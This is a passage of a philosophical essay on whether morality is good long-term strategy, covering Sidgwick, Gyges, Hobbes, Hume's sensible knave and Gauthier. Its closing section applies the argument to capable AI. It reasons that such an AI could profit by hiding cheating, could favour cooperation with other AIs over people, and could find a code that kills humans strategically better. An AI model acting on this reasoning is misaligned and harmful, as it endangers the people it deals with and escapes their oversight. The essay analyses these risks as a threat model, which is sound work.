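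If defenders instead use "self-interest" in its ordinary sense, it may not support enough of morality. Hooker (1986), in *Why Should I Be Moral?*, argues that caring about a fairly small number of people serves a person's own interest, but morality requires more. Someone with a loving family and loyal friends already has most of the benefits of caring about others. She would need a further reason to care about a stranger in another town.

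Henry Sidgwick had taken the traveller's question more seriously than Prichard did. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he looked for principles of conduct that any reasonable person would consider self-evident, and found two that can conflict. One requires her to seek her own greatest happiness over her whole life. The other requires her to give everyone's happiness equal weight, because nobody's matters more from an impartial point of view.

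The café game shows how prudence and impartial concern can conflict. If the traveller pays, she and the owner get 3 each, for a total of 6. If she leaves without paying, she gets 4 and he gets 1, for a total of 5. Leaving is therefore the prudent choice, but impartial concern favours paying because the total is higher. Sidgwick could find no higher principle to rank the two. He thought that the law, other people's opinions and a person's own conscience usually make duty the happier choice, but not always. A just God could make it the happier choice in the remaining cases, but Sidgwick didn't think he could prove that there was one. He concluded that when duty and interest really conflict, reason supports both, and a person will act on whichever impulse happens to be stronger.

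On Sidgwick's view, someone can know what her duty is and still reasonably ask why she should do it when she would lose so much by it. That counts against Prichard's claim that the question is a mistake. It doesn't help the justification reading, though, because Sidgwick thought that the impartial reason to do her duty holds whether or not she benefits. If duty always served a person's long-term interest, Sidgwick's conflict would never arise in practice, but there would still be two reasons that happened to agree. His view also supports the older tradition only in part, since many of its members think that duty comes first.

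Sidgwick noticed that people can challenge prudence in the same way as morality. Just as an egoist can ask why she should give up her own happiness for someone else's, somebody who lives for the moment can ask why she should give up a pleasure today for the sake of herself at seventy. People who defend morality as long-term strategy assume that this second question has a good answer. But if all she wants now is the pleasure, they can't answer her by appealing to what she wants now. Prudence may therefore need as much defending as morality does.

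Derek Parfit thought Sidgwick had given up too soon. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that impartial and self-interested reasons can be compared, though only roughly. It would be absurd to let many people die to spare oneself a minor injury. In less extreme cases, Parfit thought, a person often has enough reason to act either impartially or in their own interest. That seems true of many real conflicts, but the price of a lunch is so small that the owner's claim to it probably outweighs the traveller's reason to keep it.

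### What the models leave out

The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Philip Kitcher made a different argument against Brian Skyrms's models of fair division. According to Volkov's (2026) reconstruction in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, they argue that being moral involves more than behaving in certain ways. Bees sacrifice themselves for one another, but nobody thinks they are moral. Moral people also feel guilty about their own wrongs and condemn other people's. The agents in Skyrms's models have only strategies and payoffs, so when everyone in a simulation ends up demanding half the cake, the model may explain how equal division spread, but not how anybody came to be moral.

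D'Arms added that the models make guilt look pointless. In the models, people change their behaviour because demanding more than half of the cake sometimes leaves them with nothing. If that were enough for real people, they would not need to feel guilty about unfair demands. Since they do feel guilty, something besides the pursuit of gain must be keeping them fair.

J. McKenzie Alexander conceded a great deal to this argument in the last part of *The Structural Evolution of Morality*. He considered giving his simulated agents a richer psychology but thought it wouldn't help. A modeller can label a strategy "punish", but the model will still fit creatures who only act as if they were punishing, whereas "we want an account of why people really punish". Volkov illustrates the point with a world in which people recite their rules each morning, which are to punish anyone who shares unevenly and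 to stop sharing if they see that others do better without it. They remind themselves that this is the most profitable way to live. They behave just as moral people do, and Alexander's models describe them equally well.

Volkov thinks Alexander conceded too much to the critics, who never specify what a model would have to contain for its agents to count as moral. Volkov therefore picks a theory that does, epistemic emotionism, on which moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions. He describes an emotion as psychologists commonly do, by what sets it off and what it inclines a person to do. For example, being cheated sets off anger, which inclines a person to make the cheat change his ways, and doing wrong sets off guilt, which inclines her to make amends. A programmer can write an emotion described this way into a model, with a situation as the input and a tendency to act as the output.

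As a demonstration, he simulated 200 agents who played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network, using the same payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 as the café game. Some agents had no emotions, while others could get angry. When a neighbour defected against an agent who could get angry, she suffered a loss on top of the usual payoff. If she had cooperated, she might also punish the defector, which gave her some satisfaction, took some effort and harmed him.

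In one version, being cheated upset her by 1 point, while punishing the defector satisfied her by 2, took 0.5 in effort and harmed him by 2. If she let the matter go, she got 0 and he kept 4. If she punished him, she got 1.5 and he got 2. He would have earned 3 by cooperating, so he could expect to do worse by cheating whenever the chance that she would punish him exceeded one half.

Agents sometimes changed strategy after comparing how well different strategies did nearby. An angry type would switch to defecting only if the gain was greater than her dislike of being cheated. Less often, agents became emotional or unemotional, depending on which type of neighbour was doing better. Volkov ran the simulation 100 times for 10,000 rounds. With the values above, cooperators with and without emotions could coexist. When he reduced the upset from 1 point to 0.1 and the satisfaction from 2 to 1.5,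 emotional defectors could coexist with emotional cooperators.

By Volkov's definition, everyone in that last kind of population is moral, including the defectors, but a population of cooperators isn't fully moral if some of them lack emotions. This follows from treating morality as something that influences conduct without always deciding it, though the result sounds perverse. He gives the example of people who feel terrible guilt because a dictatorship forces them to inform on their neighbours. They plainly have a morality even though their conduct is bad.

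Volkov calls the simulation "woefully bad" as a serious model of anger, partly because real anger also warns onlookers not to try the same thing. He didn't investigate whether the results hold under small changes in the assumptions. The model can't represent what anger feels like, and he thinks no model could. He accepts that a critic can always reinterpret the angry agents as cold creatures imitating anger, though he expects this reading to become less plausible as models become more detailed. He doesn't claim that emotionism is the right theory of morality. He needs only one reasonable theory that a model can represent, since Alexander had said there was none.

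He succeeds in that limited aim, but his demonstration has a further problem. As he describes it, the satisfaction of punishing counts towards the payoffs that decide which type spreads. An angry agent who punishes gets 1.5 points in the example, but without her feelings she would get only 0.5, which is 1 point minus the 0.5 for the effort of punishing. Enjoying revenge doesn't in itself increase fitness. To explain why anger evolved, a model would have to show that angry people do better in material terms, for example because cheats learn to leave them alone, as Frank argued.

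D'Arms and Kitcher's argument, like O'Connor's point that selection acts on psychology only through behaviour, implies that the motive reading can't be inferred from the models. It doesn't refute the function reading. The justification reading is outside the dispute. Volkov says that the models describe how morality arose and aren't meant to establish what it should be, so even a perfect model of guilt wouldn't settle whether the traveller ought to feel it.

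### What condemnation is for

Most of these accounts, whether or not they appeal to emotions, treat morality as a way of achieving cooperation. DeScioli and Kurzban doubt this because people not only follow moral rules but also condemn strangers who break them. A customer at one café who hears that a diner left another without paying may be indignant, although he has lost nothing and might provoke the diner by condemning him.

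The usual evolutionary theories explain conscience, by which DeScioli and Kurzban mean the use of moral ideas to guide one's own conduct. These theories don't automatically explain condemnation. For instance, a person who avoids incest avoids its biological harm, but that doesn't explain why she wants other people punished for it, especially since she may gain if her rivals harm themselves.

They also argue that moral judgement is badly designed for promoting welfare. About 90 per cent of people say it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people onto a track where it will kill one. About 90 per cent also say it is wrong to save the five by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, although this too exchanges one life for five. If moral judgement had evolved to help relatives, partners or the group, one would expect it to depend on the number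 of survivors.

J. McKenzie Alexander could answer that moral rules are heuristics, and that a generally good rule such as "never kill" can be expected to fail in unusual cases such as trolley problems. DeScioli and Kurzban argue, however, that the rule saves people no effort in these experiments, since participants judge welfare accurately when asked about it separately. People also drop other useful rules when following them would be disastrous, as when a driver goes through a stop sign because a truck is skidding towards her from behind. And moral judgements are not simple, since they depend on whether the person acted or merely let something happen, whether she meant the harm, and whether she used the victim as a means. A penguin's wing looks like a poor wing because it evolved for swimming, and DeScioli and Kurzban suspect that moral judgement likewise looks like a poor guide to welfare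 because it evolved for something else.

DeScioli and Kurzban propose that condemnation came first and that conscience evolved partly as a defence against it. If other people will punish you for certain acts, it helps to sense which ones. Conscience would then focus on acts rather than their consequences because condemners do. This would also explain why Batson's participants knew the fair procedure but ignored it when they could get away with it.

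In 2009, Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban left open what condemnation is for. Their 2013 paper, *A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality*, suggests that it helps bystanders choose sides in a dispute. If bystanders all back their own friends, quarrels grow into feuds, and if they all back the stronger party, the strong become tyrants. If they instead oppose whoever broke a known rule, they all end up on the same side. Such a rule has to be public and easy to apply, but it doesn't have to do any good, which could explain why so many codes contain food taboos alongside bans on theft.

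The trolley evidence is weaker than it looks. A theory of partner choice doesn't predict that people will maximise the number of survivors, because few of us would want a friend who might push us off a bridge to save more people. The envelope game and the model of rigid norms show how ignoring the consequences in a particular case can make someone easier to trust. DeScioli and Kurzban themselves accept that inflexible rules can be useful because of how others respond to them. Their stronger evidence is that people with nothing at stake still condemn others, which theories of conscience don't explain.

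If they are right, the function reading fails in the form most of its defenders prefer, which holds that moral rules spread because they helped people cooperate. A weaker form survives, because each person still does better by obeying the rules than by turning everyone against her. But this is equally true of a rule against trading with an outcast family, so the justification reading implausibly implies that an act is wrong whenever enough people will punish it. A conscience that evolved for defence could still make someone sincerely feel that cheating is wrong, just as hunger makes people want food even though it evolved because it helped them have offspring.

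The traveller is hard to explain on this theory. DeScioli and Kurzban expect conscience to weaken when condemnation is unlikely, and she was alone at the café. They could reply that a defence works best if it is cautious, since she can never be quite sure nobody will find out. That may explain why she would feel uneasy about leaving without paying, but not why she would still think she owed the money if she were certain of getting away with it.

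## When wrongdoing pays: secrecy and unequal power

Suppose the traveller could be certain that nobody would ever discover her cheating, at home or abroad. People then couldn't turn her away for it or warn their neighbours. Someone much stronger than everyone around her would be just as safe even if they saw everything she did, because they couldn't stop or punish her. Anyone who thinks morality is good long-term strategy has to explain why either of them should behave morally in these cases.

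### The ring of Gyges

The classic story about secrecy comes from Plato's *The Republic*. Glaucon, one of the speakers, describes what he takes to be the common view, that justice is like medical treatment, which people choose only for its results. On this view, people would most like to wrong others without being punished, and they most fear being wronged without being able to retaliate. Few people are strong enough to do all the harm they like and suffer none, so most agree to stop harming one another. In terms of the café game, they settle for 3 points because they can't get 4 and are afraid of getting 1. Glaucon adds that a man strong enough to resist such an agreement would be mad to accept it.

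Glaucon then tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who takes a gold ring from a corpse after an earthquake opens the ground. When Gyges turns the setting towards his palm, he becomes invisible. He arranges to go to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon says that a just man and an unjust man would behave the same way if each had such a ring. He adds that people would publicly praise anyone who had the ring and left his neighbours' goods alone, but would privately think him an idiot.

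Glaucon predicts that nobody would resist doing wrong, and also claims that doing wrong would be best for them. That prediction is too sweeping, but only slightly if Batson's participants are typical, since most of them favoured themselves.

His claim about advantage is harder to answer. He asks Socrates to compare a thoroughly unjust man who has a reputation for justice with a just man who has a reputation for injustice. The unjust man holds office, marries whomever he likes and grows rich. The just man is whipped, tortured and finally impaled. Anyone who recommends justice only for its rewards has to prefer the unjust man's life.

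Glaucon's brother Adeimantus blames moral education. He says parents tell their sons to be just, but only for the sake of a good name and the positions and marriages that come with it. A clever boy will conclude that he needs only to seem just. If adults had always taught children that injustice is the greatest evil a soul can contain, everyone "would have been his own watchman", which is a good description of an internalised norm. But Adeimantus wants the lesson to be true as well as effective, since otherwise parents would just be frightening their children into honesty.

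The function reading can accommodate Gyges's ring, because a rule can spread by benefiting people who usually have witnesses, even if it would disadvantage the few who never do. The ring is a bigger problem for the justification reading, which requires that Gyges have a reason not to kill the king.

### Hobbes's answer to the Foole

Thomas Hobbes tried to give such a reason without relying on the state of anyone's soul. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he imagined a critic, the Foole, who accepts that people make agreements and call it unjust to break them. The Foole asks only whether breaking an agreement might sometimes be reasonable, especially if the gain would let a man ignore other people's opinions and even their power. One example is killing a king to take his crown, as Gyges did.

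Hobbes limits his answer to cases where the other side has already done its part or where some power can enforce the agreement. The café qualifies because the owner has already served the meal. Hobbes argues that people should judge an act by the results they could foresee, so a man who does something likely to destroy him has acted foolishly even if luck saves him. Where everyone is a possible enemy, nobody can survive without allies. Someone who thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can join or stay with them only if they misjudge him, and he can't reasonably count on that. An attempt to seize a crown will probably fail, and success would teach others to try the same.

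This is good advice for a member of a small band with enemies on every side, where expulsion means death. It is less convincing in a settled country, where people can often count on others' mistakes. Hobbes also describes a man who declares that he thinks cheating is reasonable, but a sensible cheat would keep quiet. And if an act is unreasonable because it is likely to end badly, the Foole can accept the argument and break only the agreements he can break safely.

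### The sensible knave

In the *Conclusion* to *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume gave this more cautious policy to a character he called the "sensible knave". Hume argued that nearly all the virtues benefit the people who have them. Kindness, for example, is pleasant in itself and wins goodwill. Justice, by which he chiefly meant respect for property and promises, may be an exception. The knave agrees that no society could survive without justice, but sees that one discreet theft will do society no great harm. He therefore follows the general rule that honesty is the best policy, and takes advantage of the exceptions.

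Hume admits that it will be difficult to find an answer that convinces a man who thinks this reasoning needs one. If the man feels no reluctance at the thought of treachery, he has lost a considerable motive for being honest, and others should expect him to act accordingly. Honest people have peace of mind and can look back on their conduct with satisfaction, but Hume doesn't claim he can argue the knave into wanting these things.

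Hume does have one argument that should concern the knave, which is that people who mean to cheat in moderation tend to give in to some unusual temptation and lose their reputations completely. Small risks also add up. A knave who runs a 2 per cent risk of exposure each time will more likely than not have been caught by his thirty-fifth attempt. Yet each attempt is still worth making unless exposure would lose him more than fifty times what he stands to gain, so the risk will deter a banker with a good name but not a man who has little to lose.

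Hume adds that even successful knaves are dupes, because they have given up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws", while the best pleasures, such as conversation and study, are free. *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* (2013) interprets his reply as a hedonistic argument that a life of modest wealth and intellectual cultivation is more pleasant and secure, and calls his defence of the just life incomplete. That seems fair, because the argument works better against luxury than against dishonesty. A man who steals to pay for his daughter's operation isn't buying luxuries. A knave can also enjoy conversation as much as anyone, and he doesn't want the one pleasure he misses, which is approving of his own honesty.

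The knave is also a counterexample to the universal version of the strategic claim, even if nobody like him exists, because he is a possible agent who would sometimes do better in the long term by cheating.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

David Gauthier tried to answer the knave by appealing to self-interest. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he assumed that people may care nothing for one another, and asked what sort of person it would benefit them to be. A straightforward maximiser does whatever best serves her own goals, so she keeps an agreement only when doing so benefits her. A constrained maximiser keeps fair and beneficial agreements with people disposed to do the same, even when she would gain by cheating, but defects against people she expects to cheat her.

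*Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) explains how she decides. She estimates how likely the other person is to cooperate, works out what she can expect if she cooperates, and compares this with what she would get if nobody cooperated, not with what she could get by cheating. In the café game, she would get 2 points if nobody cooperated, so she cooperates whenever she thinks the other player is more likely than not to do so.

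If everybody could see what everybody else was like, a straightforward maximiser would get 2 points from everyone she met, since nobody would trust her. A constrained maximiser would get 3 from others of her own kind and 2 from the rest, so she would do better as long as there was anyone of her own kind to meet.

Even this simple argument has a gap. If each of two constrained maximisers cooperates only if she expects the other to, both may wait for ever. Mintoff considers redefining a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with constrained maximisers, but that definition is circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested that constrained maximisers could instead look for some other trait in each other, such as readiness to return cooperation when the other player has already moved. This is the trait that matters at the café, where the owner moves first. A straightforward maximiser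 doesn't have it, because once she has eaten she gains nothing by paying.

### When people can hide what they are like

Real people are partly transparent, or "translucent" in Gauthier's term. His more realistic argument depends on how often they judge one another correctly.

Subtracting 1 from each café payoff and dividing by 3 gives 1 for exploiting someone, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When a cheat meets a constrained maximiser, he exploits her with probability *q*, which happens when she mistakes him for a constrained maximiser and he recognises that she is one. Otherwise, both players defect. Suppose that half the population is constrained and that people meet at random.

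Half of a constrained maximiser's meetings are with her own kind, and in a fraction *p* of these she gets 1/3 more than she would from mutual defection. The other half are with cheats, and in a fraction *q* of these she gets 1/3 less. On average, she therefore receives

1/3 + *p*/6 − *q*/6.

A cheat gains 2/3 whenever he exploits somebody, which he does in a fraction *q* of half his meetings, so he averages

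1/3 + *q*/3.

Being constrained is the better policy if *p* is more than three times *q*. The table gives average payoffs for two pairs of values.

| | *p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximiser | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Cheat | 0.40 | 0.47 |

People in the right-hand column are still fairly good at recognising honest partners, but cheats fool them twice as often, which reverses the result. The result also depends on *r*, the share of the population that is constrained. Honesty is the better strategy only if *p* is more than (1 + 1/*r*) times *q*. The values on the left meet this condition when more than two people in seven are constrained, but the values on the right never meet it, whatever the value of *r*.

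These averages don't apply equally to everyone. An unusually good liar in the population on the left would get 0.45 by being constrained, like anyone else. If he cheats and succeeds with probability *s*, he gets 1/3 + *s*/3, which is more than 0.45 once *s* exceeds 0.35. Gyges, who always succeeds, gets 0.67. So Gauthier's argument gives people a reason to be honest only if they are bad at pretending to be, and it gives good pretenders a reason to cheat.

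Gauthier thought constrained maximisers would have a strong reason to get better at spotting cheats, but cheats have just as strong a reason to get better at lying, and the argument doesn't settle who would win. If Frank is right that emotions are hard to fake, *q* may stay low. That doesn't help at the café, where the owner serves anyone who sits down, so a cheat gets the same lunch as an honest diner without paying.

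Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined the calculation to allow for accidental exploitation, which might happen, for example, when only one of two constrained maximisers recognises the other. With the café payoffs, such accidents would not harm constrained maximisers on average, because a player who gets 1 and a player who gets 0 have more between them than two who get 1/3 each. His main criticism is that the reasoning applies only to a single actor who enters a population of people who follow rules rather than make rational choices of their own.

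Mintoff's related objection is that Gauthier has a person take into account that others are choosing too when she decides whether to cooperate, but treats everyone else's disposition as fixed when she chooses what kind of person to be. The left-hand column shows why this matters. If people expect fewer than two in seven to be constrained, each does best to cheat, and if they expect more, each does best to be constrained. Either expectation therefore comes true, and rational choice alone doesn't settle which one they will have.

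Gauthier called the choice between dispositions a heuristic device, only a way of asking which disposition it is best to have. Mintoff doubts that this helps, because Gauthier would still be treating other people's dispositions as fixed in asking that question.

### Keeping the disposition once it has done its work

Suppose being constrained does benefit the traveller, and the owner served her because he could see she was honest. Now that she has eaten, her honest disposition can do nothing more for her at this café. The objection is that a rational person would drop it and leave without paying.

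Parfit (2001) pressed this objection by pointing out that people would do even better to seem trustworthy while really being prudent. He reports Gauthier's reply that people are too translucent for that. They would sometimes fail to hide their intentions when making agreements, so on balance they do better to be really trustworthy. Gauthier then argued that because being trustworthy is in people's interest, it is rational for them to act on that disposition, even when they know that a particular act will be worse for them. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, says Gauthier believed this argument justified moral conduct from instrumental rationality alone.

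It is doubtful that an act is rational just because it comes from a beneficial disposition. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit gave a counterexample, adapted from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him, and tells the robber that he loves his children and wants them killed. It was rational to take the drug, but what he says under its influence is still irrational. If so, the traveller could have benefited from being honest and still have made a mistake, judged by her own goals, when she paid.

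Gauthier later narrowed his principle in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), which argues, roughly, that it is rational to carry out a plan if doing so still leaves a person better off than if she had never adopted it. A diner whom the owner served only because she was visibly honest passes this test, since she gets 3 points by paying and would have had 2 if he had turned her away. The traveller at an ordinary café fails it, because the owner would have served her anyway and she would have done better there without the plan of paying.

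### Creatures that cannot retaliate

A strong enough wrongdoer doesn't need secrecy for protection. In *Of Justice*, an earlier section of the same *Enquiry*, Hume claimed that justice exists only because it is useful to society, and that people stop owing it to one another where it is useless. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, for instance, nobody would have invented property.

He then imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans, but so weak in body and mind that they could never make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. People would be bound by humanity to treat them gently, but would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. The creatures would own only what their masters allowed them to keep.

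Hume thought humans plainly stand in this relation to animals. He said the superiority of Europeans over American Indians had "tempted us to imagine ourselves" in the same position, and to abandon both justice and humanity. In many nations, he added, men had reduced women to something like slavery, though women could usually break up the men's alliance and win a share of their rights. His wording suggests that the Europeans were wrong about their position, but on his theory they could only have been wrong about how weak the Indians were. If the Indians really had been helpless, his theory implies that taking their land would have been cruel but not unjust.

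Annette Baier's *Hume on Resentment* points out that Hume describes the creatures' situation in social-sounding terms, such as command, obedience and possession, although he denies that they and their masters form a society. He thinks true society exists only among rough equals, whose interests help determine its conventions. Creatures who can't make the strong worse off have no influence on the rules they live under.

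The café game gives the same result. A master of Hume's creatures is even safer than a landlord who gains as much from open conflict as from fair dealing. The master can take 4 points from the creatures every day, and they can never reduce him to 2, however often they meet him and however well they know his character.

### Outside Gauthier's agreement

Gauthier reached a similar conclusion from his own premises. If people should constrain themselves only in agreements that benefit everyone who keeps them, they have no reason to constrain themselves for someone who can contribute nothing. He accepted that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

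Gauthier thought there were limits to the terms the strong could impose on people who can contribute. In one of his stories, some masters tire of paying for whips and guards. They offer to free their slaves if the slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. The slaves accept, but once free they see no reason to keep serving. Gauthier concluded that people will willingly keep an agreement only if nobody brings gains from earlier coercion into it. He therefore required bargainers to start from a position in which nobody has gained by making someone else worse off.

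Gauthier's argument protects slaves only as far as masters gain more from their willing work than from their forced work. Suppose forced labour brings a master 10 points a year and guards take 3, leaving him 7. Free workers would produce 12, but a fair wage would take 6, leaving him 6. He does better by keeping the slaves. Gauthier can say that the slaves owe the master nothing, but he can't show the master that freeing them is in his interest.

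### Concern for people who have nothing to offer

Many people care about the victims in these cases anyway. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that this concern goes further than strategic accounts can explain. The usual evolutionary theories predict moral concern for one's own group, and perhaps for outsiders who can trade or retaliate. Yet many people now think all human beings have basic rights, whether or not they could help or harm anyone else, and many object to cruelty to animals. These beliefs have changed laws, often against the interests of powerful people.

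Buchanan and Powell still consider evolution relevant. They think humans readily exclude outsiders when they face threats such as disease, scarcity and hostile groups, and can become more inclusive when those threats recede. People can then use reasoning to criticise the limits of their own moral codes. On this view, the strategic account explains part of morality, but not why it extends to people with nothing to offer.

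Raemon's *Morality as “Coordination”, vs “Do-Gooding”*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, distinguishes conduct that is wrong because it damages people's ability to work together from conduct that is wrong because empathy or principle condemns it. Groups have an incentive not to harm their own members or outsiders they could trade with. They have no such incentive to spare people who can't trade or collaborate with them, so they tend to spare them only once they are secure enough themselves.

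Raemon infers that a group should secure cooperation before devoting much to altruism, and even suggests that lying to people one must work with might be worse than letting others torture and kill people one can't coordinate with. This may be sensible advice about what a group can manage, but it is hard to accept as a ranking of wrongs, because it makes the seriousness of torture depend partly on whether the victim could have been a useful partner.

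A defender of the strategic account might deny that concern for the powerless did much to change laws. One reader of Raemon's post wonders how far the campaign against slavery was an attempt by some rich and powerful people to bring down others. The same reader mentions John Laurens, an abolitionist from South Carolina, as a probable case of real concern, because his father was a prominent slave trader and abolition would probably have harmed him. Rivalry may well explain why some campaigns succeeded. But accusing a planter of cruelty to his slaves will damage him only if the audience objects to cruelty, so the rivals' strategy depends on other people having a non-strategic motive.

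### Alliances and changes of fortune

The strong are also seldom as safe as they think. Hobbes observed in *Leviathan* that the weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others in the same danger. He also argued that even if people are naturally unequal, those who think they are equal will make peace only on equal terms, so anyone who wants peace has to accept them as equals.

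Alliances can give the strong a reason to deal fairly when no weaker person could do so alone. If conflict brings the landlord 3 points, a single tenant can't make him behave. But if all his tenants withhold their rent together, and this lowers his payoff from conflict to 2.5 points, he has a reason to deal fairly once the chance of future dealings reaches (4 − 3)/(4 − 2.5), or about 0.67. The strong can combine too, however, as the men in Hume's example did. Animals can't form alliances against farmers. People can act on their behalf, but then those people's concern for animals needs explaining.

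Power can also change hands. Suppose that the stronger side can always take 4 points and leave the weaker with 1, that fair dealing brings each side 3, and that people who lose power are treated as they treated others. Someone who expects to be weaker a fraction *f* of the time averages 4 − 3*f* by exploiting others and 3 by treating them fairly, so fairness benefits her if she expects to be weaker more than a third of the time. A smaller fraction could be enough if losing power would be much worse than in the café example.

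This is a good reason for politicians to respect the rights of the opposition. It also supports some protection for the helpless, because everyone begins life as an infant and most people can expect to be frail in old age. But a healthy adult has already been looked after as a child, and some inequalities don't reverse. A farmer cannot become a pig, and uncertainty gives no reason for restraint to a ruler, human or artificial, who can make their position permanent.

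### Sympathy beyond its original use

The most promising explanation of concern for the permanently weak is that sympathy arose because it benefited those who felt it, but extends to cases where it doesn't. If Tomasello is right, people came to care about others because they depended on them. People who feel sympathy for a partner in pain may also feel it for a stranger or a dog, even though neither can repay them. Toddlers who help an unfamiliar adult for no reward may be acting on this wider sympathy.

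Hume had a similar view of how far sympathy reaches. He thought everyone has at least a little concern for humanity, and so disapproves of tyrants in any country or age. Ambition and vanity are often stronger, but they give people different aims and have nothing to do with most of mankind. People base their shared language of praise and blame on their concern for humanity because it inclines them all the same way.

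This suggests how the powerless can have some protection without any force of their own. One neighbour's pity for a beaten dog may be too weak to make her act. But if the whole street feels the same, the owner will lose friends, which gives him a strategic reason to stop. As in the campaign against slavery, that reason exists only because other people care about the victim for the victim's sake.

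A defender of the function reading can call this concern a by-product of sympathy that was originally useful. Selection might not have removed it because it did little harm to those who had it, or because people distrust anyone whose kindness depends too obviously on what the other person can do for him. That is a reasonable answer, but a defender who gives it concedes that some moral rules, including some that people are proudest of, spread for reasons other than the benefit of following them. Sympathy also doesn't reliably protect people. The Europeans in Hume's example presumably had as much of it as anyone, and they still treated the Indians without humanity.

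The justification reading fails despite these replies. Imagine slaveholders who know that their slaves will never be able to resist, that nobody will take the slaves' side, and that their own families will always stay in power. They feel no pity, so they won't feel guilty either. Freeing the slaves would bring them nothing they want. If moral rules bind people only because following them is to their advantage, these slaveholders are doing nothing wrong.

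## Whether a capable agent's strategy would give it moral values

A slaveholder who can never lose his power has nothing to gain by freeing his slaves. A highly capable AI might one day have that kind of power over people. Some people hope its capability would make it behave better than the slaveholder, for the following reasons.

1. A moral code is what good long-term strategy recommends to any agent that deals with others.
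2. A highly capable agent finds good strategies.
3. So a highly capable agent will act morally.
4. An agent that reliably acts morally will come to value doing so.
5. So a highly capable agent will have moral values.

"Capable" here means good at achieving goals, whatever they are, so the second step is true almost by definition. The first step holds only under conditions that may not apply to a very capable agent. The fourth wrongly equates what an agent does with what it values.

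### How capability changes the best strategy

Decent conduct is in an agent's interest when it has future dealings to protect, it cares enough about the future, and others can see what it did and hurt it by withdrawing their cooperation. An AI might well care enough about the future, but the more capable it is, the better it may be at hiding what it does and the less it may need anybody's help.

Suppose an agent plays the café game with a 0.9 chance of another meeting each time, so it can expect nine more. If it cheats, it gains 1 point now. If the victim finds out and never forgives it, it loses 1 point at each later meeting, or 9 in all. Cheating is therefore the better strategy if victims discover fewer than one cheat in nine. An agent that learns to hide its cheating can cross this threshold without any change in its goals. Hume's knave looks for safe exceptions to honesty, and a more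 capable agent with the same strategy will find more of them.

Someone who believes in a single best code for all agents might identify it with something like the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would have without an agreement. Suppose an AI and a person can produce 10 units together. If neither could produce anything alone, the solution gives them 5 each. If the AI could produce 8 alone and the person nothing, only 2 units are left to share, so the AI gets 9 and the person 1. If the AI could produce all 10 alone, the person gets nothing. On this interpretation, even the best code gives people less as AIs become able to produce more without them.

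Some decision theorists think agents have a further reason to cooperate, even if they won't meet again. Under functional decision theory, an agent takes into account that others who reason as it does will reach the same decision. Let *c* be the chance that the other player in a single café game makes the same choice. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3*c* + 1(1 − *c*), or 1 + 2*c*, and defecting has one of 2*c* + 4(1 − *c*), or 4 − 2*c*. Cooperation is better when *c* exceeds three quarters. Two copies of one program could easily meet this condition, but a program and a person might not. The theory may therefore give AIs a reason to cooperate with one another that doesn't apply to cooperating with people.

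### Care, cooperation and deference

Altruism towards another agent can take at least three forms, and each suits a different gap in capability.

| | What the altruist respects | Whom it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | The other's welfare | Those much less capable, such as infants and animals | Conflict with people who have their own idea of what is good for them |
| Cooperation | The other's ability to pursue its own goals, through honesty and fairness | Rough equals | Exploitation by cheats |
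| Deference | The other's instructions, through loyalty and humility | Those who are more capable and trustworthy | Exploitation by bad leaders |

An agent often has strategic reasons to cooperate with equals, and it can have strategic reasons to defer to someone wiser whom it can trust. It seldom has strategic reasons to care for those who have nothing to offer. If AIs become far more capable than people, people will depend on this last kind of altruism, which strategy is least likely to produce.

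Care alone might not be enough either. A well-loved pet has a comfortable life but little say in it. An AI that cared only about people's welfare, as it understood welfare, might run their lives for them, or change their goals because that was easier than satisfying them.

It is also debatable whether principles such as honesty belong among an agent's values or only in its strategy. People care about honesty for its own sake, probably because evolution could produce cooperation more reliably that way than by leaving each person to work out the benefits. They go on caring even when the benefits end. Love may have evolved because it strengthened useful partnerships, but most people would still want love in the world if it stopped being useful.

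One objection is that an agent who values cooperation both for itself and for what it brings counts the same thing twice. This isn't a serious problem, since somebody can enjoy walking to work and also be glad to save the fare. A better objection is that people don't value honesty in the way they value other things. Someone who values happiness usually wants more of it, but hardly anyone wants to maximise the amount of honesty in the universe.

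A possible compromise is to value other agents' welfare and their freedom to pursue their goals, and to treat honesty and loyalty as firm principles that serve those ends. This works for an agent that already cares about others. An agent that holds the same principles but doesn't care about others has a reason to be honest with them only while honesty serves its own goals.

### A code that leaves people out

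Suppose someone takes the code that serves the long-term interest of every intelligent social agent and adds a rule telling them to kill the humans. If humans couldn't resist effectively, the amended code would be a better long-term strategy for the remaining agents, because they could use the resources humans had been using.

A defender can reply that people should make sure they contribute something to the AIs' well-being. He may think this is safer than building AIs to value people and hoping they still do after they modify themselves, though neither approach is entirely safe.

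For AIs to have a strategic reason to keep people alive, people would have to contribute more than machines could with the same resources. Suppose a person produces 10 units a year of something AIs want, using land and energy with which machines could produce 12. She is useful, but the AIs would gain 2 units a year by replacing her. While people maintain the data centres that AIs run on, the AIs have a strong reason to keep those people alive, but that reason weakens as machines take over the work.

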